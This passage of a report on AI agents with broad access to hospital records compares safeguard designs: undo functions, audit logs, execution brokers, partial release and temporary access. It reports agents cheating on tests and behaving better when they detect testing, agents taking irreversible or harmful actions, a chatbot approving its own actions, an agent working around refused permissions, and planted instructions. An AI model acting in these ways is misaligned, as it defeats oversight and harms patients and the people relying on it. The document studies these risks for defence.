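A hospital can still withdraw the agent's access, change its instructions or ask the developer to retrain it. It can do the first two within hours and without a disciplinary hearing. Suspending an agent immediately also raises less of a fairness problem than suspending staff, because if the agent turns out to have done nothing wrong, only the work it would have done is lost.

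The threat of consequences may change an agent's behaviour in advance, and researchers have tested this more directly on agents than on hospital staff. Kouremetis gave the models the same 23 exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

That is a large effect, but its cause is unclear, as it was in the email trial in the previous section. The strict instructions explained the rules as well as threatening a penalty, and the explanation may account for most of the effect. Four models cheated more when warned, and eight still passed some exercises by cheating. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Similarly, if a hospital forbids an agent to open relatives' charts, the agent might get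 the same information from letters or test results.

A newer model seems to break rules less often when its instructions mention observation. In one test by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

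If the result holds up, hospitals could use it by truthfully telling an agent at the start of every task that they check its accesses. Unlike the warnings that the AMA objects to, this would not take up any clinician's time. But the result would also make trials less trustworthy, because an agent that behaves better when it sees signs of being tested could do well in a hospital's trial and worse in daily use.

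The people who deploy agents do have something to lose. The Dutch authority fined HagaZiekenhuis for its own weak controls, not for its staff's snooping, and a hospital could hardly expect more leniency if an agent did the snooping. This liability can affect which agent a hospital buys. Gray Swan's figures suggest that the choice matters, since one of the models mentioned above cheated ten times as often as another released the same week.

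How the law will divide the blame is less clear. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access to data. A hospital, a software vendor and a model developer may each blame one of the others. Liability won't make any of them more careful if none of them expects to pay.

### One correction or one fault in every copy

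Agents suit the hospital model better than people do in one respect, because review can improve the behaviour of every copy of an agent. A hospital that runs 1,000 copies of the same agent can correct them all by changing their shared instructions. When the Sørlandet trust disciplines one secretary, the other 587 carry on as before, except perhaps those who hear about it.

A correction affects only the copies that share whatever was changed. New instructions at one hospital don't affect the same agent at another, and retraining a model doesn't help hospitals that still use the old version. Retraining may also reduce a fault without removing it. When Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents in a simulation, the model involved in the worst incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

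Copies of a model share faults for the same reason they share corrections. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same test, and the model attacked the same real target in each.

Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of misusing records in a given week, independently of the others. About ten will do so in a typical week, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent have a 1% chance each week of developing a shared fault, for instance after an update, that makes them all misuse records that week. The average is still ten a week, but all the misuse falls in about one week in 100, so a hospital that judged the agent by its first year would probably see none.

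Real agents fall between these extremes. Copies of the same model don't all behave the same way, as a cheating rate of 8% shows, and they are given different patients and instructions. Planted instructions bring them closer to the bad extreme, because an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy can put it in letters to every hospital that uses the model.

### Limited or reversible harm

Unlike a nurse who has read a neighbour's chart, an agent may well keep nothing after its task ends, unless its software saves notes for later. It also has no former partner to track down and no colleagues to gossip with. An agent that opens a record needlessly may therefore do much less harm than an acquaintance who snoops, and if nobody has seen the results, the hospital may be able to delete them.

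The number of charts can outweigh this advantage. In the example, the agent opened 1,400 times as many charts without need as the clerk did. Even if each opening did only a hundredth of the harm, the total harm would be 14 times as large.

Information also leaves the agent quickly. The father's diagnosis may go into Webb's summary, which Dr Shah reads, and from there into a letter to Webb, who may not have known about the diagnosis. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring earlier versions of files does not undo a message already sent. A planted instruction may send the information straight to somebody who intends to misuse it, which is closer to a hacking attack than to snooping.

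Agents that can write to charts, order tests or change bookings raise the problem that Povey's rule about reversible procedures was meant to solve. If an agent deletes an allergy from a chart and a doctor then prescribes the drug, restoring the entry doesn't undo the treatment.

The Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) describes a small case of this kind. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made bookings further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. The user got what they had asked for, but the removal harmed someone who had no part in the request. In a hospital, an agent might remove a patient from a waiting list for surgery in the same way.

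Reward Hacking in the Wild collected reports of incidents, of which about 79% caused little or no lasting damage and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Many of the reports come from sites used by programmers, who can often undo damage because they routinely keep old versions of their work, so the share of irreversible or critical harm could be higher in a hospital. Even at 3.4%, a large number of incidents could harm many patients.

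Developers say much more in public about what agents can do than about how to repair damage they cause. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, six clearly showed points at which someone could step in, two clearly showed means of recovery, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an agent's actions. The sample was not representative, and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish.

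Webb's father would have particular trouble challenging the access. If the agent worked in Dr Shah's session, the father's access history would show only that a cardiologist at his hospital had opened his chart, and he would have no reason to question the entry.

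## How do AI agent designs combine broad permission with later review?

Some designs let an agent act first and rely on logs or an undo function afterwards. Others reserve overrides for people, release only part of a record, or give the agent only temporary access. Researchers have tested several of these designs on cloud systems or artificial data, but apparently none on real patients' records.

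To compare these designs, suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare discharge summaries for the newborns on one ward, and the agent is meant to open only those babies' charts. One of the babies, Ella Price, is going home tomorrow. Her summary should give her mother's hepatitis B result, because a baby whose mother carries the virus needs extra vaccine doses. The result is missing from Ella's chart but is in her mother's. Her mother is a patient on another ward, and the mother's chart also contains psychiatric notes.

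To finish the job, the agent has to open the mother's chart, draft an order for the vaccine, and send the summary to the family doctor.

### Act first, undo later

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *GoEX* that people check the results of an agent's actions instead of approving each action beforehand. They argue that results are often easier to judge than the code that produced them, but accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

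The GoEx software has two safeguards, one of which is an undo function. When the agent sends a command to another program, GoEx looks in a table for a command that reverses it. If the table has none, GoEx asks the language model to write one, and then records whether the reversal worked. With a database, GoEx can instead hold a change open until the user accepts or cancels it, which is more reliable but slower.

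The other safeguard limits the damage from actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. GoEx gives the agent only the credentials its task seems to need, which it identifies by searching the user's request for the name of the service. A request to send a Slack message therefore does not give the agent access to the user's bank account.

Patil and colleagues did not measure how often the reversals work or how much damage the limits prevent. Their example of limiting damage is to let an agent read emails but not send them. In a hospital, a limit like that would still let the agent read charts it doesn't need. A request that mentioned the record system would also give the agent access to every chart that the credentials cover.

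*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the user or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log or backup can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

| Action | Possible remedy | What remains |
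|---|---|---|
| Drafting the vaccine order | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody has acted on it |
| Giving the vaccine | Cancel later doses | The dose already given |
| Opening the mother's chart | Delete the agent's copy | Anything the agent has already passed on |
| Sending the summary | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient has read |

Even if a hospital has a full backup of a chart, restoring it to undo an agent's edit could delete a nurse's newer note, because several people write in the same chart. In tests on files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an earlier version also erased changes that someone else had made since.

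Several designs therefore treat external effects separately. *Cordon* (2026) lets software roll back local changes but requires it to delay, audit or compensate for any externally visible effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be remedied. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each program report to the agent whether it can reverse an action and by what deadline. Such features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

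Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and for anything the software does not recognise. By default, their software asks for approval for any action classed R2 or higher. Sending moves to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless every recipient is on an approved list. In the example, the agent could open the mother's chart without asking but would need approval to send the summary.

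One study tested its approval rules by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. The rules would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. But they would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. The labels used to classify actions are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same.

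### Logs built for accountability

If a hospital cannot undo a disclosure, it can at least find out how it happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five properties that an agent system needs for this:

1. **Action recoverability.** The log shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it.
2. **Lifecycle coverage.** The log includes refusals, retries and approvals. If the software refused to open the mother's chart and the agent then found her result in a midwife's letter, the auditor can see both steps.
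3. **Policy checkability.** The log contains the information needed to decide whether the agent followed the rules.
4. **Responsibility attribution.** An auditor can trace an action back through the programs and people that led to it.
5. **Evidence integrity.** Nobody can secretly change the log. In the strongest version, entries carry digital signatures, and each contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry breaks the chain.

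For the third property, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many entries there are. For example, the agent might be allowed to open an unassigned chart only with a doctor's approval. If the log doesn't record approvals, a reviewer can't tell from it whether opening the mother's chart was a violation.

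The evidence comes from three tests. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues take this as a sign that such projects are not ready for auditing, but the evidence is indirect because a security flaw is not the same as a gap in the log.

The second test used Aegis, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Aegis can allow the action, block it or hold it for a person, and it writes a signed log entry. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It typically delayed each action by 8.3 milliseconds, which would add about seven minutes a day for the agent in the previous section that opened 50,000 charts a day. But at the same error rate, Aegis would wrongly flag 600 of that agent's actions a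 day, which would take a person ten hours to review at one minute each.

In the third test, the researchers examined what an auditor can recover when the log is missing. They had several agents hide a statistical signal in the text they wrote, and could then attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. This could help to show which agent wrote a misleading sentence in a discharge summary, but not which charts the agent had opened.

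Nian and colleagues also answer the objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them. They reply that people still need to know why the software blocked an action, what happened after it allowed one, and who approved an exception. Checking actions beforehand also produces better records. This is a good argument for both blocking and auditing, but it doesn't show that a hospital can rely on audit alone, because their best evidence for good logs comes from a program that can also block actions.

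The same team built all three tools and has not yet fully audited a working system. Aegis records which agent performed an action but only part of the chain of requests behind it. The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for a doctor's approval, so it would not cover a hospital's central rule that staff open only the charts their work requires.

### Only a person can break the glass

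Another approach is to let agents propose changes but leave emergency overrides to people. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, designed such a system for cloud computing, where an agent might open a port in a firewall or change a database. The agent has no credentials for making changes. Each change goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a specific change.
2. A separate program checks the proposal against the organisation's rules and issues a signed certificate.
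3. The broker, the program that controls access to the system, checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked or already used the certificate, and that conditions have not changed since it was issued.
4. The broker creates a temporary credential for that change, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

If the broker cannot complete a check, it refuses. An authorised person can then sign an emergency override under a separate policy. The override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. The agent has no access to the override credentials, so it cannot break the glass by inventing an emergency.

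In tests by He and Yu, the broker rejected every request across nine kinds of fault and attack, including forged, outdated and reused certificates, each tested 1,000 times. This result assumes that nobody can reach the system without going through the broker. The broker doesn't assess whether a certified change is sensible, so it will carry out a harmful one if the earlier check approved it. It typically added 28 milliseconds to a change in one cloud system and 137 in another. If the broker fails, no agent can change anything.

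The system has a larger gap for hospitals because it controls changes but lets agents read without a certificate, so the agent could open the mother's chart. A hospital would also have to put reading under the broker's control and set a rule for which requests to certify.

Reserving overrides for people also means that work may stop when nobody is available. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes an agent preparing a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it. A qualified clinician must then review the order. If none is available in time, the agent must wait or stop, and the software never treats silence as approval.

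Zabolotnii requires an action to pass every mandatory check, because a good result on one check should not make up for failure on another. In tests on invented programming cases, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked. It did as well as Zabolotnii's stricter rule only after its settings were adjusted in hindsight. On new cases written by another company's model, even the stricter rule let through 35 of 79 harmful actions, because it had no check for the problem. Similarly, a hospital will miss a mix-up between two patients if it checks whether a doctor approved an access but not whose chart it was.

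### Releasing only what the emergency requires

Break-the-glass access usually opens the whole chart. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes a health record system that releases only the parts of the chart relevant to the emergency. A health professional supplies the patient's biometric identity and readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The software uses the readings to identify emergencies such as cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction.

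A fixed table links each emergency to relevant categories of records. If *S* is the set of emergencies and *E* the set of links in the table, the software may release the categories

*L* = {*l* : (*s*, *l*) ∈ *E* for some *s* in *S*}.

A separate authority then issues a signed, temporary token that names the requester, the patient and the permitted categories. The clinician receives a short brief instead of the full chart, and the system logs the token's use. This calculation excludes the patient's consent settings, so an old refusal cannot block emergency care.

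Muslim and Grégoire tested the method on artificial records for six emergencies. The brief contained 7% to 22% of the items in 500-item records and 4.5% to 14.6% of those in 1,000-item records. These figures measure how much the software withheld, but not whether a doctor would have needed any of it. The researchers say the brief keeps the clinically essential information, but they used the table to decide what counted as relevant. A test with emergency doctors and real charts could reveal what the table leaves out.

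This system would deny the discharge agent access because the agent is not a health professional and has no emergency readings to provide. Partial release would still suit the case well, since the agent needs one test result and has no use for the psychiatric notes.

### No standing permission

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) rejects broad permission. It argues that any access that lasts longer than a task is dangerous, because people collect permissions over time and an attacker who steals an account gets all of them. In this design, nobody has standing access to data. A temporary "data contract" states who may use which data, for how long and for what purpose. The software copies that data into an isolated space called an enclave, disconnects from the original database, and only then lets the user in.

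They also object to emergency accounts that always have powerful permissions. An emergency account should have no permissions of its own and be used only to request them. Several people would have to approve each request, the access would expire automatically, and the security team would get an immediate alert.

The white paper, from the company AlienGiraffe AI, describes well-known security failures but does not test the design. In one case, a mistake by Toyota left data open to the public for almost ten years. The paper also uses a breach at Microsoft to argue against permanent emergency access, but it reports that the attackers got in through an old test account that had accumulated permissions, not one kept for emergencies. Most of the cases involve outside attackers, so they provide little evidence about curious employees.

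Temporary access would limit how much an agent could read by mistake or because of a planted instruction. If the contract covered only the mother's hepatitis B result, the agent couldn't read her psychiatric notes. But someone has to decide in advance what each contract covers, and requiring several approvals could be dangerous at night, when only one doctor may be on duty. Discharge summaries suit this approach better because they can usually wait an hour.

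### What agents on the market do

Commercial agents mostly rely on the user or a model to approve actions, rather than on later review. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposals aimed to spare users effort, state permissions precisely, or enforce them predictably, but none fully achieved all three. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permission later.

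The commercial agents differed widely, even within one company:

- **ChatGPT's chat mode** asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting.
- **ChatGPT's agent mode**, which controls a remote browser, offered no such settings. It opened Gmail without asking.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's programming agent, had an optional mode in which a model reviews actions in the user's place. It was off by default, and users could not turn it on for some tools and off for others.
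- **The Claude chatbot** had a setting called "Needs approval", but sometimes approved actions itself. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and explained that the user's request had implied permission.
- **Claude Cowork**, a desktop agent, did not let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session.

Michael and Roesner add that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model makes all approval decisions. Letting a model approve a draft is reasonable, since the user can delete it. The setting in the Claude chatbot was a problem because it implied that a person would decide. These products change quickly, so some details may already be out of date.

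Asking users for permission often fails because they stop paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests among Claude Code users. Together with the survey, that rate suggests that many approvals are habit, though it could also mean that most requests are reasonable.

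In the survey, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result after the agent finishes, but 42.1% sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Lasting information or audit logs were wanted by 57.9%. A log that people can search when something goes wrong may be more useful to them than text they have to follow as the agent works.

Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to approve read-only requests, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These views are compatible for programmers, because much of what their agents read is ordinary code. Nearly everything an agent reads in a hospital is sensitive, so a rule that treats reading as low-risk would suit hospitals poorly. Respondents were volunteers, recruited mostly through professional contacts and social media, and hospital staff may behave differently.

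After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to forbid a goal as well as a single action, and that permission requests should state whether the action can be undone.

### The missing result under each design

The designs leave many choices to the organisation that installs them. The table assumes that the hospital follows each design as published and that the agent's log-in could technically open the mother's chart.

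| Design | Open the mother's chart | Draft the vaccine order | Send the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | Permits | Permits, with undo | Permits without a reliable undo, or refuses if the hospital withholds the credential |
| Five undo classes | Permits | Permits if the software can restore the chart exactly | Delays for approval, unless the family doctor is on an approved list |
| Aegis | Permits, refuses or delays according to the hospital's rules, and logs the decision | Same | Same |
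| Execution broker | Permits, because reading is outside its control | Refuses without a certificate, and logs the decision | Refuses without a certificate, and logs the decision |
| Emergency brief | Refuses | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data enclave | Refuses until a contract covers the result, then permits and logs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commercial agent set to ask | Delays until the user or a screening model decides | Same | Same |

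Three of the designs would let the agent read the mother's whole chart, including psychiatric notes, without asking anyone. These designs come from software and cloud computing, where the main worry is that an agent will delete or change something. Aegis could prevent the access only if the hospital had written a rule against opening unassigned charts.

The agent could instead ask the doctor who will sign the summary to look up the result, breaking the glass if necessary, and add it to Ella's chart. This would take the doctor a few minutes, but the agent would never see the psychiatric notes, and the log would record the access under someone who is treating Ella and can explain it.

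If this happened several times a week, the hospital could let the agent read that one test result for the mother of any baby on its list. Ardagna and colleagues recommended the same step for social workers who repeatedly had to break the glass. The agent would still have to ask when the database did not link a baby to the woman who gave birth, for example after a surrogate pregnancy.
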